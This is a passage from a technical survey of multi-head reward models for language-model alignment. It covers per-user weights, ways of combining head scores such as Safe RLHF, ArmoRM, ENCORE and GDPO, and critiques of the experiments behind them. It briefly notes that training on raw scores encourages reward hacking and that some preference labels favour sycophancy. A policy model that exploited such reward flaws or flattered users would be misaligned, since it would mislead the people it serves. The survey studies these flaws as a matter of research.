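The paper's account of one maze also shows how flexible that explanation is. The text says PrefMMT narrowly won and explains why a simple maze wouldn't benefit from several experts, but the results table shows PrefMoE ahead, 65.1 to 60.4.

### Weights for each user

If a dataset records who made each choice, a reward model can learn shared heads and a separate set of weights for each user u:

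r_u(x, y) = Σ_k a_uk r_k(x, y)

With 4,096 features, a separate linear head for each user would have 4,096 weights. With eight shared heads, each user needs only eight weights, which is a more realistic number to learn from a few dozen choices. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses this design and learns the heads from prompts that several users have judged. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also recommends many shared parameters and few personal ones, so that a model can adapt quickly to a new person. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also proposes grouping similar users and learning one reward per group when individuals provide too little data.

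In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested whether personal weights improve predictions. They split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, then removed the deviations. Their main test used 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset of individual preferences, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The full model's accuracy on new choices was about 3 points higher than the pretrained reward model's 64.0%. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For new users, fitting personal weights to five comparisons gave predictions 1.2 points less accurate than using the shared weights alone. Personal weights also had no reliable benefit on PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries.

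The method can find strong differences between users. For simulated users with opposing tastes, accuracy was 91% using each user's own direction and 52% using one direction for everyone. The real users may differ less, or in ways that a linear head on this backbone can't express.

Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug behind the high published accuracy of LoRe, an earlier method with shared heads and personal weights. LoRe's code formatted chosen responses as ordinary text but rejected responses as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response by punctuation. Fixing this lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

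Luo and colleagues' success with five examples does not necessarily contradict these results, because their "users" were criteria such as humour, each applied consistently to every example. A real person's choices mix many criteria with a good deal of noise. Recombining heads works well for fitting a clear criterion, but there is much less evidence that it works for individuals.

### Learning one policy from several user types

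Separate rewards can also help when everyone will use the same policy. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) aim for the highest reward averaged across user types. DPO can't recover that average from anonymous choices. Like a single reward model, it ranks responses by Borda count.

They then suppose that one person of each type labels every pair. A modified DPO loss then does lead to the right policy, given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. For example, suppose the two groups from the earlier example, who choose A with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.15, count equally. Both choose A 13.5% of the time and both choose B 8.5% of the time. When they agree, they choose A 61% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.46. Apart from rounding, this is the sum of the two groups' gaps, 2.20 and −1.73, so halving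 it gives their average.

The drawback is that 78% of the labelled pairs go unused. With four types, two resembling each group, the share rises to 97.5%. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any direct loss that reliably finds the right policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on a pair only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give it.

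Learning a reward for each type avoids the waste, because every choice helps train the reward for the type that made it, and a developer can average the rewards afterwards. The researchers object that training and storing separate reward models takes a lot of compute and storage, but heads on a shared backbone would need much less of both. This is a good theoretical argument for a head per group, if developers know which group each annotator belongs to. It also assumes that people choose more consistently when they care more. If they don't, the average can understate what a group has at stake, as in the Pell Grant example.

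### A spread of scores from one head

Wang and colleagues' diffusion head can represent disagreement without dividing people into groups, because when it scores the same response repeatedly, the scores can form a high cluster and a low one.

For helpfulness, the head's predicted distributions differed from those of the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2 by 0.80 rating points on average, compared with 1.03 for a model that predicted a single value. The head's scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses that had received both high and low ratings, but also for 38% of the responses on which annotators' ratings differed by at most one point, so separate clusters are only a rough sign of disagreement.

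The spread helps developers decide when to trust the reward model. When the researchers discarded the 30% of comparisons with the most uncertain scores, accuracy on helpfulness rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. Penalising uncertain scores helped by less than 0.4 points when the model had to choose a response every time. The spread can also show that people disagree, but it doesn't show who prefers what, as a head for each group would.

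Pairwise choices alone also cannot determine the size of the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves this for normally distributed rewards. For example, doubling every average score and every standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. To solve this, the paper adds labels for how likely each response is to exceed two fixed levels of quality. Wang and colleagues' 19-attribute version avoids the problem by training on ratings.

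### Different heads, same choices

Heads learned from choices have a more basic ambiguity. Suppose a model learns two heads, r_1 and r_2, and a user gives them weights of 3 and 1. Now replace the heads with r_1 + r_2 and r_1 − r_2, and change the weights to 2 and 1:

2(r_1 + r_2) + (r_1 − r_2) = 3r_1 + r_2

Replacing two heads with their sum and their difference leaves every user's reward unchanged, provided each user's weights are converted to match. If the original heads measured correctness and safety, the new ones measure correctness plus safety and correctness minus safety. Both sets explain every choice equally well, so more choices of the same kind can't determine which set is right.

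Eldagla and colleagues prove that the heads can be mixed in any reversible way without changing the model's predictions. Because this mixing can make a head look more or less like "safety", they interpret only each user's total reward and the shared total. PCA removes the ambiguity by requiring the heads to be at right angles, but this requirement is a mathematical convention, not evidence of people's reasons.

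Richer feedback helps recover separate objectives, but only up to a point. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people say that two options are equally good, or that they can't compare the two because each is better in some way. Under their model of how people answer, two objectives can be recovered except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. The sum of the objectives can always be recovered, so this ambiguity doesn't affect a policy trained on the equally weighted sum.

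A developer who wants to inspect a safety head, or give safety more weight, therefore needs some information about how the learned heads relate to the attributes. With three heads, the unknown mixing consists of only nine numbers, so a small set of attribute labels could be enough to determine it, if some combination of the learned heads captures each attribute.

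## Combining head scores into one decision

Suppose a reward model has one head for helpfulness and one for safety, both on a scale from 0 to 10. It scores three responses to the same prompt. A gets 9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, B gets 6 for both, and C gets 3 for helpfulness and 8 for safety. All three are Pareto-optimal, so the scores alone don't determine which is best, and someone has to choose a rule for combining them.

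| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | B |
| 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.2 for safety | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.0 | A |
| Lower of the two scores | 2 | 6 | 3 | B |
| Safety of at least 7, then most helpful | Excluded | Excluded | 3 | C |

Every rule for combining head scores requires a value judgment about how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and more accurate heads wouldn't remove the need for that judgment. A small change in the weights can change the winner. Under a weighted sum, C wins if the weight on helpfulness is below 0.40, B wins between 0.40 and 0.57, and A wins above 0.57.

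Most projects that train language models on several rewards combine the scores into one number before training, according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). The methods it lists include fixed weights, weights that change during training, constraints with an adjustable penalty, and Tchebycheff scalarisation, which rates a response by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score.

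### Fixed weights

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

R = Σ a_k r_k

With linear heads, this is equivalent to a single linear head, so it helps only if training on separate labels improved the features. It is still easy to inspect, provided the scores have comparable scales. If the safety head ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, equal weights would give A 14.5, B 33 and C 41.5, and C would win. But adding a constant to every safety score wouldn't change the ranking.

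Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, averaged the scores of five heads, which rate accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to context. Each score has a weight of one fifth, so a user can see how much each attribute contributed to the reward. The team first trained a backbone on pairwise choices, then froze it and trained the heads on it. Two large language models supplied the labels for the heads by scoring 18,800 responses from 1 to 5 on each attribute.

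A single head, trained on the same features to predict the average of the same five labels, averaged 66.4% across four benchmarks and two model sizes, compared with 67.0% for the five heads. The gap was 0.2 points with the 4B model and 1.1 with the 8B model. The results can differ because each head's output passes through a logistic curve before the averaging, so the five heads aren't equivalent to one linear head. The original reward model, trained only on pairwise choices, averaged 61.9%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the new labels and a richer set of features, and very little from keeping five scores.

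### Minimums and thresholds

A developer who doesn't want helpfulness to make up for danger can use the lowest score as the reward:

R = min_k r_k

This rule depends on the zero point of each scale. If every safety score were 5 points higher, the minimums would be 7 for A, 6 for B and 3 for C, and the least safe response would win. This is a serious problem for heads trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, because their zero points are arbitrary and can differ between prompts.

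Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, dealt with the arbitrary zero by comparing each response with a reference response:

R = Σ_k log σ(r_k − r_k,ref)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r_k − r_k,ref) is the chance that a person prefers the response to the reference on attribute k. If "good" means better than the reference, adding the logarithms of these chances gives the log of the chance that the response is good on every attribute. This assumes that, for a given prompt and response, judgments on different attributes are independent.

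In one example, a response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two attributes, while another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. Their raw scores have the same total, because the odds multiply to 81 in both cases (9 × 9, and 9/11 × 99). The transformed scores give the balanced response a higher total, because its chance of being good on both attributes is 0.81, compared with about 0.45 for the other. With a drift penalty of 1, the best policy raises the balanced response's probability by a factor of 1.8 relative to the other.

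The transformation also reduces the incentive to raise scores that are already high. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Training on raw scores makes the second ten times as likely relative to the first, while training on transformed scores makes it only about 1% more likely. A learned reward model probably can't distinguish such responses reliably, so training on raw scores encourages reward hacking.

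The reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" for harmlessness, and an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt for helpfulness. The researchers trained policies with PPO at many strengths of the drift penalty, using separate reward models with 220 million parameters each. At every level of drift, policies trained on the transformed sum improved on the starting model in both qualities more often than those trained on the raw sum, according to a separate evaluator model. This is stronger evidence than most because it compares policies at equal drift. But the transformation also helped when the researchers trained on one reward, so better combination explains only part of the gain.

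Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a similar idea from economics, where each extra unit of a good is usually worth less than the last. They set a threshold τ for an acceptable score and treat scores on either side differently. With the settings they chose, a score r becomes:

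- log(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ
- β(r − τ) if r is at or below τ

Suppose a developer transforms only the safety scores in the opening example, with τ = 7 and β = 2. A's safety score becomes 2 × (2 − 7) = −10, so its total is −1. B's total is 6 − 2 = 4, and C's is 3 + log 2 ≈ 3.7. B wins even though its safety score is below the threshold. With β = 3, B's total falls to 3 and C wins. The threshold is therefore soft, and β controls the penalty for falling below it.

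The researchers transformed the harmlessness reward, left the helpfulness reward alone and trained a 2-billion-parameter policy on the sum. A 27-billion-parameter judge preferred this policy to one trained on the plain sum in 75% of harmlessness comparisons that weren't ties, and in 52% of helpfulness comparisons. Counting ties as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%. But the baseline weighted the two rewards equally, while the transformation, with β = 2, doubled the weight of harmlessness wherever its score was low. A plain sum with more weight on harmlessness might have narrowed the gap.

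One test suggests that the shape of the curve matters. Removing the extra penalty while still flattening the high scores made the policy much less helpful, because it kept dodging questions.

A stricter approach treats some attributes as prerequisites. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) divides its criteria for search answers into bottom-line requirements, such as factual consistency, and desirable behaviours. The behaviour scores multiply the reward when the bottom-line scores are high enough. The paper avoids a weighted sum on the grounds that a policy tends to exploit whatever is easiest to improve, such as length, at the expense of facts.

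### MORLAIF's comparison of rules

*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) compares seven rules for combining scores. Its method, MORLAIF, trains a separate preference model for each of 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, on choices made by GPT-3.5-Turbo. It then trains a policy on the combined scores with PPO. The rules include a weighted sum, the minimum, the median, a low quantile and three others that are easier to follow with the opening example.

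| Rule | Formula for n scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft minimum, T = 2 | Σ p_k r_k, where p_k ∝ exp(−r_k / T) | 2.2 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 1 | mean − λ · variance | −6.8 | 6.0 | −0.8 |
| Geometric mean | (r_1 × … × r_n)^(1/n) | 4.2 | 6.0 | 4.9 |

All three favour B because its scores are balanced. The soft minimum moves from the plain minimum towards the average as T rises. The geometric mean requires positive scores, which Bradley-Terry heads don't guarantee. Subtracting the variance suits an ensemble better than heads that score different attributes.

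Two of these rules can also lower the reward when a score improves. If A's helpfulness rises from 9 to 10 and its safety stays at 2, its soft minimum falls from 2.21 to 2.14, and its mean minus variance falls from −6.8 to −10. Neither rule is monotonic, because raising a given score does not always move the reward in the same direction. Williams writes that a rule must be monotonic for training to remain tractable.

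Every rule for combining head scores predicted human choices better than a single preference model did. Williams then used each rule to train policies based on GPT-2-medium, a small, old language model, and had GPT-4-Turbo compare their responses. Every policy beat the single-model baseline, and the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise.

Williams probably found little difference between the rules because of his data. When the scores tend to rise and fall together, the mean, median and minimum rank most responses the same way. Some of his principles were fairly strongly correlated, and most of his test conversations may not have involved a choice like the one between A and C. His result is a good reason not to worry much about the rule for everyday chat, but it is weak evidence about requests where helpfulness and safety conflict.

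The weighted sum revealed a problem in the data. Williams fitted its weights to human choices by logistic regression, and sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, because people tended to choose the more sycophantic response. A developer could set that weight to zero without collecting new labels. Doing so slightly lowered accuracy on the dataset, as one would expect if the dataset's labels favor flattery.

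### Safe RLHF: a limit on average harm

A developer may find it easier to state a limit on harm than an exchange rate between harm and helpfulness. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm, and look for the most helpful policy that stays within a limit:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

The number d makes the limit stricter as it rises. The two models don't share a backbone.

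A limit is useful only if the cost has a meaningful zero, which pairwise choices can't supply. This is where the annotators' safe and unsafe labels come in. Let s be +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The loss for a pair is:

loss = −log σ(C_more − C_less) − log σ(s_more · C_more) − log σ(s_less · C_less)

"More" and "less" refer to the more and less harmful responses. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. In the first round of training, the cost model's sign matched the safety label for 95.6% of test responses, but the model ranked pairs by harmfulness with only 74.5% accuracy.

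To enforce the limit, the researchers use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable price on harm:

maximise E[R] − λ(E[C] + d), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between improving the policy and updating λ. While the average cost is over the limit, λ rises, which increases the penalty for harm. Once the policy is safe enough, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more.

In the opening example, let the cost be 7 minus the safety score, so A has a cost of 5, B has 1 and C has −1, and let d be 0. A maximises R minus λ times the cost when λ is below 0.75, B when it is between 0.75 and 1.5, and C when it is above 1.5. At exactly 1.5, B and C are tied. A policy that produces each half the time has an average cost of 0 and an average helpfulness of 4.5, which is higher than the 3 it would get by always producing C.

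That policy satisfies the constraint even though half its responses miss the safety threshold. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but they constrained the average cost instead because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible response. This matters for a chatbot that occasionally gets a question about poisons, since many harmless answers can offset a dangerous one in the average.

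The example also shows that the multiplier method still uses a weighted sum. If λ settles at 1.5, cost counts 1.5 times as much as reward in the final objective. The method finds this weight automatically from the limit d, so people make the value judgment by choosing d instead of the weight.

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with fixed weights on cost of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF on GPT-4's judgments of both qualities. Testing seven weights is fairer than using a single untuned baseline, though the best fixed weight might lie between 1 and 2.

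Two experiments tested whether the cost model needed both kinds of label. Using an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost improved harmlessness much less than using both. Conventional RLHF with one overall preference label on the same first-round responses also improved harmlessness much less, although it made the policy considerably more helpful.

After three rounds, people flagged 2.45% of the policy's responses as harmful, down from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Its Elo score, computed from human judges' head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. But each round added new preference labels, and from the second round the researchers attacked the model themselves to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. The gains reflect all of these changes, so the comparison with fixed weights is better evidence of the multiplier's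 effect.

### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

A gating network sets the weights from the prompt x, so C could win the opening example for a medical question and A for a crime novel:

R = Σ_k g_k(x) r_k(x, y)

The weights are usually non-negative and add up to 1. Because they depend only on the prompt, all responses to one prompt are scored with the same weights. Gating can therefore change which extreme scores highest, but it can't select a compromise that scores below an extreme under every weighting, such as the (4, 4) policy, which always scores below at least one of (10, 0) and (0, 10).

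The reference design is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They built it in three steps on FsfairX's frozen 8-billion-parameter backbone.

The researchers first trained 19 linear heads to score qualities such as helpfulness, honesty, safety and code readability, using about 585,000 rated examples from eight datasets. They scaled all ratings to between 0 and 1 and left missing labels out of the loss. They kept similar attributes separate when different raters supplied the labels, so there is one helpfulness head for HelpSteer's human annotators and another for UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores. Since the backbone was frozen, this step was ordinary linear regression, which they ran on a CPU.

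Second, they corrected for length. Most of the heads gave higher scores to longer responses, and a gating network with non-negative weights can't subtract that bias. They therefore adjusted each head:

r′_k = r_k − λ_k r_verbosity

Each λ_k was chosen to make the adjusted score uncorrelated with the verbosity head on UltraFeedback. If λ_k is 0.3, a long response that scores 0.8 on attribute k and 0.9 on verbosity drops to 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.53. A shorter response that scores 0.7 and 0.4 drops only to 0.58, so it now ranks higher. The correction removes an average tendency, so it will penalise long answers too much when the length is useful and too little when it is padding.

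Third, they trained the gating network, which has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, on roughly a million pairwise choices from ten datasets. They used the Bradley-Terry loss and kept the heads and backbone frozen.

| RewardBench category | FsfairX, single head | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Hard chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
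| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

ArmoRM came within 0.3 points of a reward model with 340 billion parameters, which made it one of the best-known arguments for multi-head rewards. But the comparison with FsfairX isn't controlled, because ArmoRM started from what FsfairX had learned and was then trained on the ratings and the million choices as well. Those choices included 80,000 pairs about steps in mathematical reasoning, which may help explain the large gain in that category. The paper doesn't include a test with a single head trained on the same choices, or one with equal weights in place of the gating network, so its results don't show how much the heads or the gating contributed.

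ArmoRM's lead hasn't lasted. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*'s tests, ArmoRM scored 65.4% on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and averaged 60.0% over four benchmarks. Skywork-8B-v0.2, a single-score model of similar size, scored 71.5% and averaged 64.7%.

In principle, ArmoRM's gating weights show which attributes mattered for a given prompt, as long as each head measures what its name suggests. Pragma-VL's weights are implicit, so they don't show this.

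### VL-MDR: selecting a few attributes

With many heads, even small weights on irrelevant ones can add noise. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VL-MDR, a reward model for questions about images. The model scores a response on 21 dimensions, including object counting, geometry and privacy, but uses only three of them.

One output layer reads the question and image and predicts how relevant each dimension is. The model keeps the top three, and a second layer sets their weights:

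α_k = exp(u_k) / Σ_j exp(u_j), summing over the three selected dimensions

A third layer computes the scores from the response. If the selected dimensions have u values of 1, 0.5 and 0, their weights are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and the other 18 dimensions have a weight of 0.

For training data, the researchers started with 414,200 preference pairs and had three large models choose the relevant dimensions and compare the responses. They kept the 321,300 pairs on which all three models agreed with one another and with the original label. The filtered data is cleaner but contains few cases where reasonable judges differ.

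They then trained several versions on the same 200,000 pairs with the same settings and tested them on VL-RewardBench.

| Version | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| One score | 64.6% |
| 7 broad dimensions, with selection | 67.1% |
| 21 dimensions, with selection but no preference labels for each dimension | 68.7% |
| 21 dimensions, with those labels but no selection | 69.8% |
| Full VL-MDR | 70.8% |

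This is much better evidence than ArmoRM's benchmark result because every version used the same responses. However, the single-score version had less information because it didn't receive the dimension labels. Selecting dimensions added only about one point to a model that already had 21 labelled scores. Accuracy peaked at three dimensions, but each training example also had three labelled dimensions, so three may not be the best number with other data.

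The advantage nearly disappeared when Chen and colleagues used the reward model to train a policy. They labeled preference pairs with VL-MDR and several other reward models, then used DPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The policy trained on VL-MDR's labels scored 101.9, 68.3, 77.9 and 4.2 on four tests. The policy trained on labels from Skywork-VL, which gives a single score, got 101.9, 68.2, 77.6 and 4.2.

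A reward model can have a dimension for a quality and still judge that quality poorly. Nearly 10% of VL-MDR's dimension labels concern safety and ethics, yet it scored 51.2% on the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench. MM-RLHF-Reward, a model of the same size, scored 92.9%.

### ENCORE: weights from rating entropy

Gating networks need extra training data, and their weights can be hard to explain. Some developers instead search for the fixed weights that do best on a benchmark, which risks tuning the model to the test. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, proposed a shortcut that requires no further training. They compute weights from the entropy of each head's ratings, a measure of how evenly the ratings are spread:

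H_k = −Σ_z p_k(z) log p_k(z)

a_k = exp(−H_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(−H_j / τ)

Here p_k(z) is the share of responses that get rating z on rule k, and τ, set to 2, controls how strongly the weights favour rules with low entropy. The idea for this weighting came from an experiment with ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination and respecting privacy. Llama 3 70B rated responses from about 70,000 preference pairs on each rule. Ratings on rules with higher entropy were less accurate at identifying the response people had chosen, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy.

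The researchers trained a ten-head model on those ratings, starting from the weights of an existing reward model, and tested several ways of combining the heads on RewardBench's safety tasks. They repeated most of the comparison with FsfairX as the starting point.

| Reward | First backbone | FsfairX backbone |
|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 83.1% |
| Gating network | 86.0% | – |
| Uniform weights | 85.5% | 77.7% |
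| Random weights | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| One rule chosen at random | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Single head, existing reward model's weights | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Single head, ordinary language model's weights | 66.6% | 72.4% |

On the first backbone, every multi-head model that combined several rules beat the best single head. Most of ENCORE's 3-point lead over uniform weights came from one of the five test sets, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On the FsfairX backbone, uniform weights did worse than both the better single head and random weights. Whether ten heads improved on a single head therefore depended on how they were weighted.

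The single-head figure for FsfairX needs some caution. ArmoRM's paper gives the original FsfairX 87.8% on RewardBench's safety category, higher than ENCORE's 83.1% on the same backbone. Li and colleagues' baseline may have had further training, or the two teams may have run the tests differently. Whether multiple heads have an advantage on this backbone depends on which figure is right.

The explanation of why entropy works is weaker than the results. Li and colleagues argue that a high-entropy rule resembles random guessing, while low entropy indicates confident ratings. A rule that gives every response the same score is a simple test of that argument. Suppose it is combined with two other rules, one that gives 90% of responses the top rating and 10% the bottom rating, and one that spreads its ratings evenly over five levels. The constant rule has zero entropy, so no rule can get a higher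 weight.

| Rule | Entropy | ENCORE weight |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same rating | 0 | 0.44 |
| 90% top, 10% bottom | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Even over five levels | 1.61 | 0.19 |

The constant rule gets the largest weight, but it adds the same amount to every response, so it never changes a ranking. It also does no harm, because the other two rules keep the same weights relative to each other.

A rule that gives the bottom rating to a random 10% of responses has the same entropy as a rule that correctly identifies the most dangerous 10%, so it gets the same weight and would do real damage. Weighting by entropy can also give an accurate rule too little weight. A rule that gives 1 to every response people chose and 0 to every response they rejected is never wrong, but half its ratings are 1 and half are 0, which is the highest entropy a two-level rule can have.

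Li and colleagues also offer a theorem that a "maximally entropic" rule's weight will stay near zero if a developer starts the weights near zero and learns them with the Bradley-Terry loss. But they define such a rule as one that doesn't rate correct responses above incorrect ones, so the result applies to uninformative rules, whatever their entropy. The perfect two-level rule shows that a rule can have high entropy and still be informative.

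The correlation between entropy and accuracy in the data may still be real and useful. Many safety rules concern rare, obvious violations, so under a good rule most responses get the same rating and a few get a very different one. Ten related rules rated by one model can't show whether the pattern extends to attributes such as correctness or creativity, where good and bad responses are both common. A developer with even a small set of human choices can check each head's accuracy directly instead of relying on entropy.

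## Using separate rewards to train the policy

A policy trainer can evaluate each response on each reward head before adding the results together. For example, a policy might write four responses to one prompt, and two heads might score them on different scales.

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum | Advantage, summing first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 1.20 | −0.07 |
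| 2 | 6 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | −0.46 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.39 | −1.34 |

Ordinary GRPO adds each response's scores, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. Response 1 ranks highest under this method because the first head's scores are so much more spread out that the second head's scores barely affect the total. The last column shows the totals when each head's scores are normalized separately before being added. Response 1 is 1.34 standard deviations above average on the first head but 1.41 below on the second, so its total is −0.07. Response 2 is above average on both heads and ranks highest.

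Dividing a head's scores by their standard deviation is the same as weighting the head by one over that standard deviation. Here the weights are 0.45 and 3.54, so giving the second head 7.9 times the weight of the first in a sum would rank the responses the same way. Normalisation recalculates the weights for every prompt, whereas a fixed sum keeps them constant. The weights depend only on how spread out the scores are, unlike Safe RLHF's Lagrange multiplier.

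Normalising each head separately suits Bradley-Terry heads, whose zero points and scales are arbitrary. But it also treats a typical difference on one head as mattering as much as a typical difference on another, which is a value judgment. That can go wrong when the responses score almost the same on a head. If the second head's scores were 0.50, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50, response 2 would get 1.73 from that head, more than the 1.41 it got for a score of 0.9. A learned head probably can't measure a difference of 0.01. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training language-model agents, proves that in GRPO, other things equal, halving the variance of the rewards doubles the minimum error in the policy update. The same arithmetic applies to each head that a trainer normalises separately.

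### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, built separate normalisation into GRPO at Nvidia. For response i, with rewards r_ik and weights w_k, their method computes:

A_i = Σ_k w_k (r_ik − group mean of reward k) / (group standard deviation of reward k)

It then normalises these totals across the whole batch of prompts, so that the updates don't grow as a developer adds rewards. Some runs failed to converge without this second step.

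The main argument for GDPO concerns pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose a policy writes two responses, and the first fails on both rewards. GRPO gives the second response the same advantage whether it passes on one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. GDPO gives it twice the advantage for passing on both as for passing on one.

In another example, Liu and colleagues wrongly write that GDPO's advantages would not all be zero. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's are all zero too, because the second reward is exactly 1 minus the first and the normalised scores cancel.

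*BalCapRL* (2026), which adapts GDPO to image captioning, generalises the argument. It proves that summing the rewards before normalising gives the same advantage to any two responses with the same weighted total, even if their individual rewards differ. Normalising each reward first usually gives them different advantages. Whether that helps depends on the weights. If a developer has chosen the right weights, responses with equal totals should get equal advantages, so the case for GDPO has to come from experiments.

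In Nvidia's experiments, computer programs supplied all the rewards. For tool calling, one reward checked the format of the output and another compared the model's tool calls with the correct ones. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. The researchers also tried a simpler fix, dropping the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model then never learned the format.

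For mathematics, one reward was for correct answers and the other was for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. On AIME, a difficult school competition, all three models lost accuracy when trained with GDPO, but they lost less than when trained with GRPO.

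The length reward was easier to earn, so the policies maximised it first. Cutting its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. The table shows AIME accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model, with the share of overlong responses in brackets. Before training, accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of responses were overlong.

| Method | Length reward for any answer | Length reward for correct answers only |
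|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) |
| GDPO | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

Each change added about three points by itself, and only the two together beat the starting model.

Evidence from other teams is mixed. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO with GRPO on summed rewards, using a 3-billion-parameter model. Programs scored tool use, and learned reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

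| Test | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, correct format | 64.4% | 93.8% |
| Tool use, accuracy on the stricter measure | 27.8% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, Alpaca prompts | 3.26 | 3.20 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, HH-RLHF prompts | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | 5.57 | 5.56 |

GDPO helped a great deal with the programmed rewards but not at all with the learned ones, which reward heads resemble more closely. The two learned rewards may already have had similar spreads, so normalising them would have made little difference.

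*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes four failed attempts to use GDPO or a variant of it. None beat a single reward in which other qualities counted only if the answer was correct. The first attempt normalised five rewards, which diluted the signal for correctness. Another ran out of memory, so not all of the failures are evidence against the method.

Separate normalisation also lets overlapping heads count twice. HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness ratings are so closely correlated that heads trained on them would produce nearly identical advantages, which together would have twice the weight of a safety head's. *CorrGRPO* (2026) uses the correlations between rewards to adjust the size of the updates. When added to GDPO, however, it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor, so the overlapping heads still count twice.

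### Cyclic preferences and the General Preference Model

A single score can't represent circular preferences, because if A scores above B and B scores above C, then A must score above C. The General Preference Model, introduced in 2025, drops this restriction. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, uses that model to supply several reward signals at once.

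The model gives each response k pairs of numbers, and each pair (u, v) is a point on a plane. It compares responses A and B on each plane separately:

s(A, B) = v_A u_B − u_A v_B

Swapping A and B changes only the sign of each of the k results. The model takes a weighted sum of these results, and the logistic function converts the sum into the probability that a person prefers A.

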